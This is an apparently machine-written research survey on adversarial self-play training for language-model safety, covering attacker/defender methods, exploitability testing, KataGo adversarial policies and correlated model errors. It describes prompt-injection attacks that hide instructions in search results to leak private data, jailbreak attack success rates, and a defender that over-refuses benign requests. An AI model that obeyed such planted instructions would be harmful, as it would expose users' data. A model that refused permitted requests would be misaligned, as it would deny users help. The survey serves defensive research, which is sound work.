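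Adapters also reduce the memory needed to compute the KL penalty. Full training needs a frozen copy of the starting model for this, which takes another 14 GB in this example. Adapter training needs no such copy because switching the adapters off recovers the starting model. *AdvSim2Real* computes its penalty this way.

Time is harder to save, because the model has to generate text for both roles in every design. Adapters reduce the number of parameters to update, but each training step still runs the whole model.

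### What sharing offers

Shared weights take less memory than two full models, and they let a skill learned in one role help the other. This happened with the programs of Singh and colleagues and with the attacker and defender in *Can Deep Reinforcement Learning Solve Erdos-Selfridge-Spencer Games?*. Separate adapters don't have this second benefit, since whatever the defender learns stays in the defender's adapter.

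Sharing one model also gives each role an opponent of similar ability. Wang and colleagues call this an automatic curriculum, because each improvement in the model also strengthens its opponent. Separately trained roles can become unequal, as SPC's generator and critic did in their second round, when training on their unbalanced games made the critic worse. But even equally able roles can be unevenly matched if one has the easier job. The negotiation games of Wang and colleagues also settled into a single outcome, even though one model played both sides.

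Another drawback of sharing weights in safety training is that the finished defender still contains whatever the attacker learned. A developer therefore cannot release the defender without the attacker, which would be possible with separate weights or adapters. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* goes further, arguing that a model able to write harmful attacks under the right prompt must be unsafe as a defender. That is too strong as a general rule, since a model might write attacks only under a prompt that users cannot supply.

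### Comparisons that change only the sharing

The largest reported effect of sharing comes from *Tool-R0* (Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues, 2026), which trained small models to use software tools. A generator invents a user's request, a list of available tools and the correct tool call. A solver sees the request and the list and has to produce the call. In each of three rounds, the generator trains and then writes 10,000 tasks. The solver then trains on the 2,000 that remain after filtering.

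Both roles start as copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The table gives the solver's average accuracy on five tests of tool use.

| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 24.85% |
| Both roles trained, shared weights | 30.42% |
| Only the solver trained | 41.65% |
| Both roles trained, separate weights | 47.84% |

Sharing weights lowered the score by 17.42 points. The shared version also scored 11 points below the version whose generator was never trained. Training the generator therefore helped only when it had its own weights.

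Acikgoz and colleagues offer two explanations. The roles need different behavior, because the generator has to explore an almost unlimited range of requests while the solver has to produce one exact call. The roles also have different rewards, so the researchers expect the gradients to interfere and the model to forget what it learned in each role. The accuracy figures are consistent with this account, but the comparison doesn't test it. If the shared version kept the alternating schedule, the schedule alone could also explain the figures, because long stretches of training on one task can make a model forget another even when the two rewards don't conflict.

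The rewards in *Tool-R0* are not zero-sum. The solver tries each proposed task eight times, and the generator earns the full difficulty reward of 1 if the success rate $p$ is between 0.25 and 0.75. Outside that range, if the solver succeeds at least once, the reward is

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{d^2}{2 \times 0.12^2}\right),$$

where $d$ is the distance from $p$ to the nearer end of the range. One success in eight earns the generator 0.58, four earn 1, and eight earn 0.11. If the solver never succeeds, the generator gets nothing, because the task may be impossible. Both roles therefore benefit when the solver goes from one success to four, while going from six to eight benefits only the solver. The generator also earns points for well-formed and coherent tasks. Sharing weights can evidently do a lot of damage even when the two roles' interests partly agree.

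Two other comparisons use adapters in both conditions and vary only whether the roles share one. In *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training*, a searcher finds evidence and a generator answers a question from it. With Qwen3-8B, a shared adapter did slightly better early in training, but separate adapters then overtook it and their lead kept growing. The paper suggests that the roles help each other at first and interfere with each other once they need to specialize.

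*STRETCH the Boundaries* (2026), by contrast, found that a shared adapter consistently outperformed separate ones. In its setup, one role writes tasks that the other should solve about half the time. The result held for both operations-research problems and negotiation, with each of the two base models tested.

One possible reason is that *STRETCH the Boundaries* also replays successful examples from earlier in training. Without replay, performance dropped sharply and the model stopped following the required format by the fourth epoch. If forgetting caused the damage in *Tool-R0*, replay might have prevented much of it. Training length could also matter, since sharing helped the searcher and generator only at the start.

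In all three comparisons, the roles are rewarded at least partly for the same outcome. The comparisons with opposed rewards change other things besides what the roles share.

### An adapter for the attacker and one for the defender

La Malfa and colleagues argue in *The Attacker in the Mirror* that Self-RedTeam's shared weights weaken its attacks. When the defender resists an attack, the update makes the safe response more likely and the attack less likely, which they say steers the model away from prompts it already handles well but not toward stronger attacks. When an attack succeeds, the update reinforces the attack and suppresses the response that made it succeed. They expect these two changes to conflict in the shared weights and leave both roles in a "stagnant middle ground".

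Much of this argument also applies to separate models. A separate attacker still learns to avoid attacks that fail, and a separate defender still learns to resist those that succeed. Only the conflict between the two roles' gradients is specific to shared weights, and La Malfa and colleagues later measured it and found it to be slight.

Their alternative, Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play (ABS), freezes the model and trains one adapter for the attacker and another for the defender. It keeps the objective and WildGuard classifier from Self-RedTeam (SRT). The table shows how often the trained Qwen2.5 models responded harmfully.

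| Test | 3B, SRT | 3B, ABS | 7B, SRT | 7B, ABS | 14B, SRT | 14B, ABS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 88.5% | 72.1% | 72.6% | 75.6% | 66.1% | 70.6% |
| DAN | 60.3% | 32.0% | 42.3% | 38.3% | 46.7% | 44.6% |
| HarmBench, adversarial | 15.6% | 8.8% | 15.6% | 15.6% | 5.6% | 9.3% |
| WildGuardTest, adversarial | 23.4% | 12.2% | 17.8% | 16.9% | 11.6% | 13.1% |
| WildGuardTest, plain requests | 5.6% | 1.9% | 0.2% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 2.2% |

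ABS did better on all five tests with the 3-billion-parameter model. At 7 billion the results were mixed, and at 14 billion Self-RedTeam did better on every test except DAN. If sharing weights seriously weakened adversarial training, ABS would likely have a more consistent advantage.

Self-RedTeam lowered the smallest model's average on five reasoning tests from 74.5% to 67.1%, while ABS lowered it only to 73.8%. Even this difference may come from how many weights each method trains, since Self-RedTeam updates all of them and ABS trains only small adapters. A 3-billion-parameter model might tolerate adapter training better even if both roles shared one adapter. Training a shared adapter, with everything else as in ABS, would test this, but La Malfa and colleagues don't report that comparison.

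La Malfa and colleagues also tested the attackers on 100 harmful requests. Against the original 3- and 7-billion-parameter models, the ABS attackers succeeded 35% and 24% of the time, and the Self-RedTeam attackers 18% and 9%. In a second test, ABS attackers succeeded against Self-RedTeam defenders 17% and 18% of the time, while Self-RedTeam attackers succeeded against ABS defenders 6% of the time at both sizes. They conclude that Self-RedTeam's shared-weight defender is more permissive. But the ABS attackers were also stronger against the original models, which alone could explain the gap. Comparing the defenders requires testing both against the same attacker.

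There is little sign that sharing made the attacks less varied. With the 7-billion-parameter model, ABS attacks averaged 251 tokens and Self-RedTeam's averaged 90, and ABS repeated its wording slightly less. But the attacks from the two methods were about equally varied in meaning, as measured by embeddings. La Malfa and colleagues think ABS attacks succeed because they are longer and more varied in wording.

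The largest version of ABS adds only 250 million parameters to the 14-billion-parameter model, about 2%, and trains in five hours on three H200 GPUs. But training was sometimes unstable, and some models ended up producing strings of exclamation marks.

### AdvGame against Self-RedTeam

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* compares Self-RedTeam with two versions of AdvGame, which both train the attacker and defender as separate models. AdvGame-GRPO scores one response at a time, as Self-RedTeam does. AdvGame-DPO-MD has a judge compare pairs of responses and trains each model to prefer the winner. It also generates the training texts with a slowly changing average of each model's recent weights.

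The table gives the attack success rates for Qwen2.5-7B. The HarmBench and WildGuardTest columns cover only adversarial prompts.

| Training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | WildGuardTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% | 38.6% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.3% | 22.0% |
| AdvGame-GRPO | 14.9% | 22.3% | 31.7% | 8.0% |
| AdvGame-DPO-MD | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 1.2% |

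These rates are not comparable with those in the ABS table. On WildJailbreak, the Self-RedTeam model scores 41.1% here and 72.6% in the ABS table, while Liu and colleagues reported 48.9% for theirs. The untrained model scores 69.6% here and 89.7% in the ABS table. At least some of the gap probably comes from how each paper decides that a response is harmful. This paper asked GPT-4o to judge the harm, not just whether the model had refused.

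Moving from Self-RedTeam to AdvGame-GRPO accounts for 2 of the 12 points that separate Self-RedTeam from AdvGame-DPO-MD on HarmBench, and 5 of 26 on DAN. The rest came with the new judge and training method. But the same move accounts for more than half the gap on WildJailbreak (19 of 33 points) and WildGuardTest (14 of 21), so HarmBench alone would understate its effect.

The move also had a drawback. AdvGame-GRPO responded harmfully to plain harmful requests more often than Self-RedTeam did (8.4% vs. 3.8% on HarmBench and 5.8% vs. 0.5% on WildGuardTest).

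None of these differences isolates the effect of sharing weights. AdvGame-GRPO separates the two models, but it also replaces the zero-sum reward with AdvGame's swapped goals and uses a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model as the judge instead of WildGuard, and any of these three changes could have helped.

In one ablation, separate weights were not enough to outperform Self-RedTeam. When AdvGame-DPO-MD generated its training texts with the current models instead of their moving averages, attack success rose to 19.9% on HarmBench and 49.5% on WildJailbreak, both higher than Self-RedTeam's rates.

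With Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, AdvGame-GRPO had the lowest attack success rates on all four tests, between 0.3% and 1.7%, compared with 9.8% to 32.3% for Self-RedTeam. But it answered only 45.6% of WildJailbreak's disguised harmless requests, while Self-RedTeam answered 72.8%, so part of its apparent safety came from refusing too much. AdvGame-DPO-MD answered 69.9% of these requests, but its attack success rates were higher than AdvGame-GRPO's on every test, including 42.0% on DAN compared with 0.3%.

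The standard Llama model refused to write attacks, so the AdvGame attacker started from a version with its refusals removed. This is an advantage of separate models, because a shared model that started from that version would also lack the refusals the defender needs.

### Preparing the attacker separately

*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) makes more use of this freedom. It first trains the attacker, but not the defender, to imitate examples of 20 ways to disguise a harmful request, with reasoning written by Gemini-2.5-Pro. It then alternates between training the defender with the attacker frozen and training the attacker with the defender frozen. The defender's reward covers harm and appropriate refusals. The attacker receives the negative of that reward plus a bonus or penalty for format, so the game is zero-sum apart from the format term.

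The safety guarantee of Liu and colleagues allows occasional unsafe responses as long as the average score is high enough. Wen and colleagues strengthen it by using a *subgame perfect* equilibrium, in which the defender must respond as well as possible to every prompt, including prompts the attacker never sends. The defender therefore gives only the highest-scoring replies. If a refusal always scores at least 0, so does every reply the defender might give, and they define a reply with such a score as safe.

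The proof doesn't depend on the attacker. Its guarantee follows from assuming that the defender is already optimal on every prompt, but in training the defender learns only from the prompts it receives. Separate weights let one role adapt while the other stays fixed, but they don't ensure that the attacker finds every prompt that matters.

Wen and colleagues say that sharing weights inevitably causes gradient conflict, and they use Self-RedTeam as a baseline. Besides separating the weights, their method changes the attacker's preparation, the safety classifier and the update schedule, so the comparison can't show how much of the better defense they report comes from separate weights.

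OpenAI has trained separate roles on a much larger scale. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) train an attacker against several defender models, all of which learn at the same time. The paper focuses on *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. For example, the attacker might replace one search result with text telling the agent to send out private data. It can try several versions on the defender before submitting one.

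The attacker earns its reward if the attack succeeds, while the defender has to resist the attack and also finish the user's original task. The rewards are therefore not exact opposites. If the defender ignores the planted instructions but fails the task, it doesn't earn the full reward, and the attacker gains nothing. Invalid attacks earn zero reward, which discourages the attacker from changing parts of the environment that a real attacker couldn't reach.

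An attacker trained against just one defender can learn that model's peculiarities instead of attacks that work more widely. Using several defenders addresses this problem, and sharing weights with a single defender can't provide the same variety. Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red found successful attacks in more scenarios than human red-teamers did and worked against defenders it hadn't trained with. Their main comparisons are with people and GPT-5.5, so they don't show whether one model trained in both roles would have done worse.

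This design takes a lot of computing power. The training used about as much as some of OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning runs, and Wallace and colleagues call it the largest documented safety training run for a language model. Several models can benefit from it, because a separate attacker remains useful after its own training ends. OpenAI used earlier versions of the attacker in training each production model from GPT-5.2 on, and GPT-Red itself in training GPT-5.6.

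## Measuring exploitability with held-out opponents

Comparing training methods fairly requires held-out opponents, because a model's self-play win rate can stay at 50% even when it has a serious weakness. For example, a model might be unable to handle an unusual opening in a board game. As long as it never plays that opening, its win rate stays at 50%, the same as a perfect player's.

In attack and defense, the win rate can settle at any value, but it is no easier to interpret. Self-RedTeam's defender had a near-perfect record against its own attacker. Liu and colleagues take this, along with better benchmark scores, as a sign that training was heading toward the safe equilibrium, but a weak attacker would have produced the same record.

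Exploitability doesn't have this problem, but researchers can compute it exactly only for small games, such as toy versions of poker.

### Training an opponent against a frozen model

The usual substitute is to freeze the model and train an opponent to beat it. In *AlphaExploitem*, a study of poker agents, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) point out that fixing one player's strategy turns a two-player game into a single-player learning problem for the other. The procedure has six steps.

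1. Freeze the model's weights, role prompt and sampling settings.
2. Decide what the opponent may do (for example, send one message in readable English) and which outside check decides who wins.
3. Train the opponent, rewarding it only for beating the frozen model.
4. Score the trained opponent in new games.
5. Subtract what a player in that role would earn at equilibrium. If nobody knows that value, subtract what the model's own training partner earned.
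6. Repeat with other random seeds and starting weights, and then test the model's other role in the same way.

The result is a lower bound. If $W(A, D)$ is how often attacker $A$ beats the frozen defender $D$, and $\hat A$ is the attacker that training produced, then

$$W(\hat A, D) \;\le\; \max_A W(A, D).$$

A high value on the left proves that the defender has a weakness, but a low value may mean that the defender is strong or only that the attacker learned badly.

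The result therefore depends on the compute budget. If the opponent's gain is still rising when training stops, a longer run would find a larger gain. A gain that has leveled off is more reassuring, but the opponent may be stuck, so a larger network is also worth trying.

An opponent's access to the model also affects how well it can exploit it. An opponent that sees only the model's answers has to learn by trial and error, while one that can read the weights can calculate which changes to a prompt would help. Developers can give their own testers more access than a real attacker would have, which tightens the lower bound on exploitability. But those testers may also find attacks that outsiders could not.

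Training an opponent from one seed is rarely enough. If each run has a 20% chance of finding a certain weakness, ten runs have about an 89% chance of finding it at least once. The best run matters more than the average, because one successful opponent is enough to prove that the weakness exists. But the best of ten scores is partly luck, so the winning opponent should play new games before anyone reports its gain.

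### Where the opponent starts

A copy of the defender is the most convenient attacker to train because it is already loaded and equally fluent. But it tends to generate the same kinds of attack that the defender would, and training can reinforce only the attacks it generates.

Suppose a disguise would always work, and a copy of the defender produces it once in a million attempts, while a different model produces it once in a thousand. Over 10,000 training attempts, the copy has about a 1% chance of trying the disguise at least once. The other model is almost certain to try it, and will do so ten times on average. Longer training helps the copy very little until it happens to try the disguise.

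Safety training can make the copy an even worse choice. The standard Llama model refuses to write attacks, so a test that used it as the attacker would find a very low attack success rate regardless of how robust the defender was.

A strong opponent can also be a poor tester. In matching pennies, for example, a player who chooses heads or tails at random with equal probability can't lose on average, but also can't profit from an opponent's bias. In poker, Murgoci and colleagues compared an agent trained only against earlier versions of itself with a second agent that also trained against deliberately flawed opponents and could look back at previous hands. Against those flawed opponents in Kuhn poker, the self-play agent won about 0.03 big blinds per hand (the big blind is the standard unit of betting), and the second agent won about 0.38. In the larger game of Leduc poker, they won about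 0.5 and 1.0, and the second agent also won more against flawed opponents that neither had faced in training. A good tester therefore has to train against the model it is testing, or at least learn to look for weaknesses.

### Playing each run against the others

A test that takes less compute uses existing opponents. In *cross-play*, researchers run the same training method several times with different seeds, then have every attacker play every defender. The table below uses invented numbers to show how often the attacker wins after three runs.

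| | Defender from run 1 | Defender from run 2 | Defender from run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Attacker from run 1** | 50% | 52% | 85% |
| **Attacker from run 2** | 47% | 50% | 81% |
| **Attacker from run 3** | 20% | 18% | 50% |

On the diagonal, each attacker faces the defender it trained with, and all three pairs are balanced at 50%. The three runs would therefore look equally successful in the training logs. But run 3 reached 50% because both of its roles are weak. Its defender loses more than 80% of its games to the other two attackers, which do things that run 3's attacker never discovered. Run 3's attacker wins only about a fifth of its games against the other defenders.

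The highest figure in each column is a lower bound on what a best response would achieve against that defender. The bound for run 3's defender is 85%, so a best response would score at least 35 percentage points above the balanced score from training.

Cross-play can't reveal a weakness that none of the attackers has found. If all three runs started from the same model and no attacker ever wrote in Morse code, all three defenders might fail on Morse code without affecting any figure in the table. Adding an attacker from another model family makes it less likely that a shared weakness goes unnoticed. So does training a new attacker against each frozen defender, which takes more compute but can find weaknesses specific to that defender.

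### Exploiting a self-play agent at Liar's Poker

In *Beyond Reasoning*, Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025) applied the best-response procedure to Solly, an agent that learned the bluffing game Liar's Poker through self-play. Solly is a small neural network, not a language model, but it uses the same weights for every player.

Each player holds a private hand of digits. Players take turns bidding on how many times a digit appears across all hands, for example "four 2s", and the next player must either bid higher or challenge. When everyone else has challenged, the bidder collects one unit from each opponent if the bid was right and pays each one unit if it was wrong. Dewey and colleagues mostly used a reduced version with three digits per hand, each from 1 to 3.

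In the three-player game, they trained a separate opponent for each seat while two frozen copies of Solly filled the others. Each opponent trained for a million steps. Against a version of Solly from early in its training, the opponents won about 1 unit per round, out of a possible 2. Against later versions they won about 0.25. Because the payoffs in each round sum to zero, a third copy of Solly would average exactly 0 across the three seats, so the 0.25 is a real gain.

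Self-play had therefore made Solly much harder, but not impossible, to exploit. Dewey and colleagues also tried an opponent with hidden layers four times the size, which did no better. They still describe the score as a lower bound, since a better opponent might win more. Finding the remaining weakness took little training compared with the billions of hands Solly had trained on.

The two-player game shows how much the choice of opponent matters. Winnings are in units per 100 hands, with the standard error.

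| Opponent | Hands | Solly's win rate | Solly's winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1,000 | 60% | 19 ± 3 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1,000 | 55% | 9 ± 3 |
| Elite human players | 100 | 48% | −4 ± 10 |
| Trained best response | 1,000 | 44% | −12 ± 3 |

Solly looks dominant against the language models and about even with people who had played for high stakes on Wall Street. It clearly loses only to the opponent trained to beat it, with a result four standard errors below zero. The human games don't contradict that result, because 100 hands are too few to distinguish a tie from a loss of 12 units.

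In games with more than two players, copies of one model can also distort a test. When two copies of o3 played against Solly, one gained 15 units per 100 hands, the other lost 12 and Solly lost 3. Dewey and colleagues suspect that the copies were in effect colluding. Both followed the same predictable strategy, so each one's bids revealed its hand to the other. Which copy benefited depended on where it sat.

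### Predictable language models at matching pennies

Language models can be exploitable even in a game with two choices. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) tested six current models on matching pennies with unequal prizes, without training them on the game. As before, the row player wants the two choices to match. In one set of games, nearly all the prizes were $10 or $20, but the row player's prize for one of the two matches was $20, $40 or $80.

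Overall frequencies were misleading in the same way as self-play win rates. With the $20 prize, Gemma 4 chose the action the prompt listed first in all 1,440 replies, so an opponent who saw the prompt could have predicted every move. Because Foster had listed each action first equally often, Gemma 4 still chose each action half the time overall, as a row player should.

To measure what an opponent could gain, Foster randomly divided the replies to each prompt in half, picked the opponent's best action using one half, and scored that action on the other half. This precaution matters with small samples. If a player chooses between two options at random ten times, the more common choice appears 6.2 times on average. An opponent that picked and scored its action on those same ten choices would seem to win 62% of the time, even though no opponent can expect to win more than half the time against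 this player.

The table shows how much more the opponent earned than it would at equilibrium, averaged over both roles and all prizes. In the last column, the model could request a random number before choosing.

| Model | Opponent's gain | Gain when the model could draw random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.9% | 6.6% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 21.5% | 3.9% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 23.6% | 3.7% |
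| Gemma 4 31B | 24.1% | 11.1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 25.8% | −1.5% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 56.2% | 13.7% |

Nemotron's figure is so high because, as the column player, it chose the first-listed action 95.5% of the time. When that was the action that could give the row player $80, an opponent who expected that choice could earn nearly $80 a round, compared with the row player's average of $18.75 at equilibrium.

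The models often identified the right strategy. In all 16 of the Gemma 4 replies that Foster read, the model calculated the equilibrium correctly and then argued for choosing one action anyway. Access to random numbers helped only when a model used them. Gemma 4 drew a number in 98% of its decisions with the smallest prize but in only 7% with larger prizes, so it remained easy to exploit.

With random numbers available, the opponent's gains against Haiku and Luna were too small to distinguish from zero. But each model had given only ten replies per prompt, too few to show that it had become unexploitable. Foster estimates that an opponent who knew the models' exact probabilities might gain as much as 14.3% against Haiku and 18.5% against Luna.

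Foster also found that two copies of a model usually made the same choice when given the same prompt without random numbers. An opponent could therefore learn a model's habits from one copy and use them against another.

### Two evaluations of the same defender

For safety-trained models, the closest thing to a trained best response is usually an adaptive attack, which adjusts its prompts to the defender. Liu and colleagues and the AdvGame paper, *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, both tested Self-RedTeam this way on Qwen2.5-7B. Between them, they used PAIR, TAP, GCG, AutoDAN and X-Teaming. The table gives attack success rates.

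| Attack | Tested in | Untrained model | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | Self-RedTeam's paper | 30.5% | 18.5% | – |
| PAIR | AdvGame's paper | 45.0% | 37.2% | 7.2% |
| TAP | AdvGame's paper | 48.8% | 40.3% | 10.0% |
| GCG | AdvGame's paper | 61.6% | 23.4% | 25.3% |
| AdvGame's own attacker | AdvGame's paper | 55.6% | 40.9% | 11.3% |
| AutoDAN | Self-RedTeam's paper | 55.5% | 33.6% | – |
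| X-Teaming | Self-RedTeam's paper | 88% | 80% | – |

Both papers find that Self-RedTeam lowers PAIR's success rate, but by different amounts. Liu and colleagues measured a drop of 12 percentage points, or 39% of the original rate. The AdvGame paper measured a drop of 7.8 points, or 17%.

Much of the disagreement is unrelated to Self-RedTeam. The untrained model is the same public model in both papers, but PAIR succeeded against it 30.5% of the time in one and 45.0% in the other. If each test used 300 requests, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 8 points, so the tests probably differed.

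Evaluations with held-out attackers could differ in the number of attempts, the set of harmful requests and the judge. An attack that works 5% of the time succeeds at least once in ten independent tries about 40% of the time. Some harmful requests are also much easier to get answered than others. The AdvGame paper used the HarmBench test set and that benchmark's default settings for each attack. Liu and colleagues used a HarmBench classifier as the judge for PAIR and AutoDAN, and GPT-4o for X-Teaming.

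Two further differences could affect only the trained model. The AdvGame paper tested a Self-RedTeam checkpoint that Liu and colleagues had released, which may not be the one they used for their own reported results. Self-RedTeam's defender learned to reason privately under a particular role prompt, and it might be less safe if an evaluator left that prompt out.

Comparing defenders within one evaluation is therefore safer than comparing them across two. Setting AdvGame's 7.2% against Self-RedTeam's 18.5% from the other paper would suggest a lead of 11 points, but the lead is 30 points when both face the same test. The 30-point figure comes from the team that developed AdvGame, so an independent test would be more convincing.

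Which defender does better also depends on the attack. Under GCG, Self-RedTeam did slightly better than AdvGame. GCG needs access to the defender's weights and often produces unreadable text, whereas AdvGame trained its defender only against readable attacks. AdvGame is clearly ahead if the test allows only readable attacks, but neither defender is clearly ahead if it allows any string of characters.

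AdvGame's own attacker gives a less even comparison, because AdvGame's defender had trained against it and Self-RedTeam's had not. The attacker wrote ten prompts for each request and succeeded if any of them worked. Its success rate was 40.9% against Self-RedTeam and 11.3% against AdvGame. AdvGame's training against this attacker could explain part of that gap, but it can't explain the similar gaps under PAIR and TAP, which neither defender had trained against.

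X-Teaming, by far the hardest test for Self-RedTeam, still succeeded 80% of the time against the trained 7-billion-parameter model, down from 88%. All the X-Teaming rates Liu and colleagues report are even whole numbers, which would fit a test of 50 requests. If so, the improvement was four requests. The success rate fell more for the 3-billion-parameter model, from 88% to 62%, and the 14-billion-parameter model, from 76% to 66%.

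The likely reason is that X-Teaming attacks over several turns, with GPT-4o planning the attack and a larger Qwen model carrying it out. Self-RedTeam's attacker sends only one message, so however well it was trained, it could not have exposed the defender to an attack that builds up gradually.

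## Blind spots that opposed roles share

Designers can let an attacker send more than one message. It is harder to see why a role would miss an error that it is allowed to exploit and would be rewarded for exploiting.

### Producing the error and scoring it

A role gains from an error only if it exposes the error, for example with a working attack or a correct objection, and the result is scored as a win.

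Suppose a writer claims that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, a myth the model picked up from its training data. The critic objects once in a thousand attempts. If the same model also judges, it will usually accept the claim and rule against the critic, which then loses a point for a correct objection. Training makes such objections even rarer, and a larger reward for winning only speeds this up.

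An outside check would give the critic its point, but it can reward only the objections that the critic makes. If each attempt has a probability $p$ of exposing the error, the chance that $N$ attempts expose it at least once is

$$1 - (1 - p)^N \;\approx\; 1 - e^{-pN}.$$

If each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of finding the error, 100,000 attempts have about a 10% chance of finding it. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 3 million attempts.

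When a response is rare, most of the attempts come before its first success. Suppose the response starts with a one-in-a-million chance and each rewarded success makes it ten times as likely. On average, the first success takes a million attempts, the second 100,000 and the third 10,000, for a total of about 1.1 million. A bigger reward would reduce only the attempts after the first success, which are about a tenth of the total.

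Competition can indirectly shorten the wait for a rare attack. Suppose 99.9% of an attacker's attempts follow a few common patterns, and the defender learns to resist them all. If the attacker drops those patterns and its other attempts keep their relative frequencies, a one-in-a-million attack becomes a one-in-a-thousand attack. But the defender must learn fast enough to make the common attacks fail, and Tava's defender did not learn that fast.

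When one model plays both attacker and defender, their shared blind spots persist because the attacker rarely sends the inputs that the defender handles badly, so the defender gets little practice with them.

### A champion that loses to a weak player

The best-documented example comes from Go, a board game in which two players place stones to control more of the board and capture groups of stones by surrounding them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program.

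KataGo learned through self-play. One network chose the moves for both sides, and one side's win counted as the other's loss. The network suggests moves and estimates who will win, and the program then searches ahead. *Visits* per move measure the amount of search. With 4,096 visits, KataGo was already much stronger than the best human players.

Wang and colleagues froze KataGo and trained a new network to beat it. The attacker started from random weights and learned only from its own moves. It could query KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but couldn't read the weights. Because an untrained network would lose every game to the finished program, the attacker first played early versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it improved.

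The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search by tricking it into passing too early. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a move could still change the result, and the same attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

Repeating the training against the repaired program produced a different attack. The new attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

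| KataGo's visits per move | Passing rule | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no search) | Yes | 1,048 | 1,048 (100%) |
| 4,096 | Yes | 1,052 | 1,007 (95.7%) |
| 4,096 | No | 1,000 | 973 (97.3%) |
| 1 million | No | 50 | 41 (82%) |
| 10 million | No | 50 | 36 (72%) |

Training this *cyclic* attacker took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The attacker still lost to human amateurs, so it had not become a better Go player. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned its strategy from its game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without a computer's help.

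Self-play could easily miss a weakness like this because the same network estimated the winner for both players. If it wrongly rated a ring as safe, the player who owned the ring had no reason to avoid it, and the opponent had no reason to try to capture it.

Other self-play programs have also been exploited. Timbers and colleagues trained an opponent that beat a replica of AlphaZero in 90% of games without search and 65% with 800 visits. The cyclic attacker had trained only against KataGo, but it won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. People have since used the same strategy to beat several other Go programs.

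### Three defenses and the attacks that beat them

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where the cyclic attack was already under way. By May 2023, the old attacker won none of 50 games against the new network, even when KataGo was limited to 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the improved networks, and it won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits.

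In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defense on later networks, along with two other defenses. One was a longer arms race of nine rounds. In each round, KataGo trained until it stopped improving against the latest attacker, and then the attacker trained against the new KataGo. The other defense changed the type of network. KataGo's developer had suggested that its convolutional network, which combines information from small neighborhoods of the board, might have learned to judge groups by a local rule that failed on large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore used self-play to train a new Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

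| Defense | New attack | Defender's visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, December 2023 network | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 network | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| More practice positions, May 2024 network | Larger cyclic group | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race | Cyclic, by the last attacker in the race | 65,536 | 42% |
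| Nine-round arms race | Cyclic, by a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The defenses made attacks harder. *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' summary, reports that the first attacker in the table won only 27% of games when KataGo used 65,536 visits. The separately trained attacker in the fifth row won only 4% at 4,096 visits. But at 512 visits, which is above the level Tseng and colleagues consider superhuman, this attacker won 81%, and its training took less than 5% of the compute used to train the defender.

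Too little sampling can explain why KataGo first missed the weakness, but not why it kept losing after practicing on so many rings. In the arms race, each new defender soon won more than 95% of its games against the attacker it had trained on, then lost to a ring of a slightly different size or with different stones inside. People found all the variants about equally easy to handle. The network had evidently learned to recognize particular rings without learning what they had in common. Rewarding the discovery of an error may therefore fix only one version of it.

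The transformer result rules out convolutional networks as the sole cause. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining cause, because an opponent that is equally strong and reasons the same way may discourage exploration. They did not test this directly, which they could have done by training against a varied population of opponents. Nobody appears to have published a similar test of a later KataGo network.

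### What the Go result says about language models

Two explanations that are hard to rule out in language-model training cannot account for the weakness in Go. A lenient or mistaken judge could not have hidden it, because the rules determine the winner exactly. The two players also could not both have gained from leaving it alone, because their rewards are exactly opposed. Self-play can therefore miss serious errors even when the two roles have no incentive to go easy on each other.

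The experiments don't show that sharing weights caused KataGo's blind spot, because nobody compared KataGo with two networks that had trained against each other from different starting points. Those networks might have developed the same blind spot. GPT-Red's training uses several defenders, which addresses a related risk, that an attacker will learn the peculiarities of one opponent.

We also can't estimate from these win rates how often a language model would fail. KataGo learned from its own games, whereas a language model is first trained on a vast amount of human writing, including arguments, tricks and corrections, so useful attacks or objections could be much more common at the outset. But a conversation allows far more possible moves than a Go board, and a safety classifier is a much less reliable way to decide who won than the rules of Go.

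### How much do models' errors overlap?

There is direct evidence that different language models make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two picked the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

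| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

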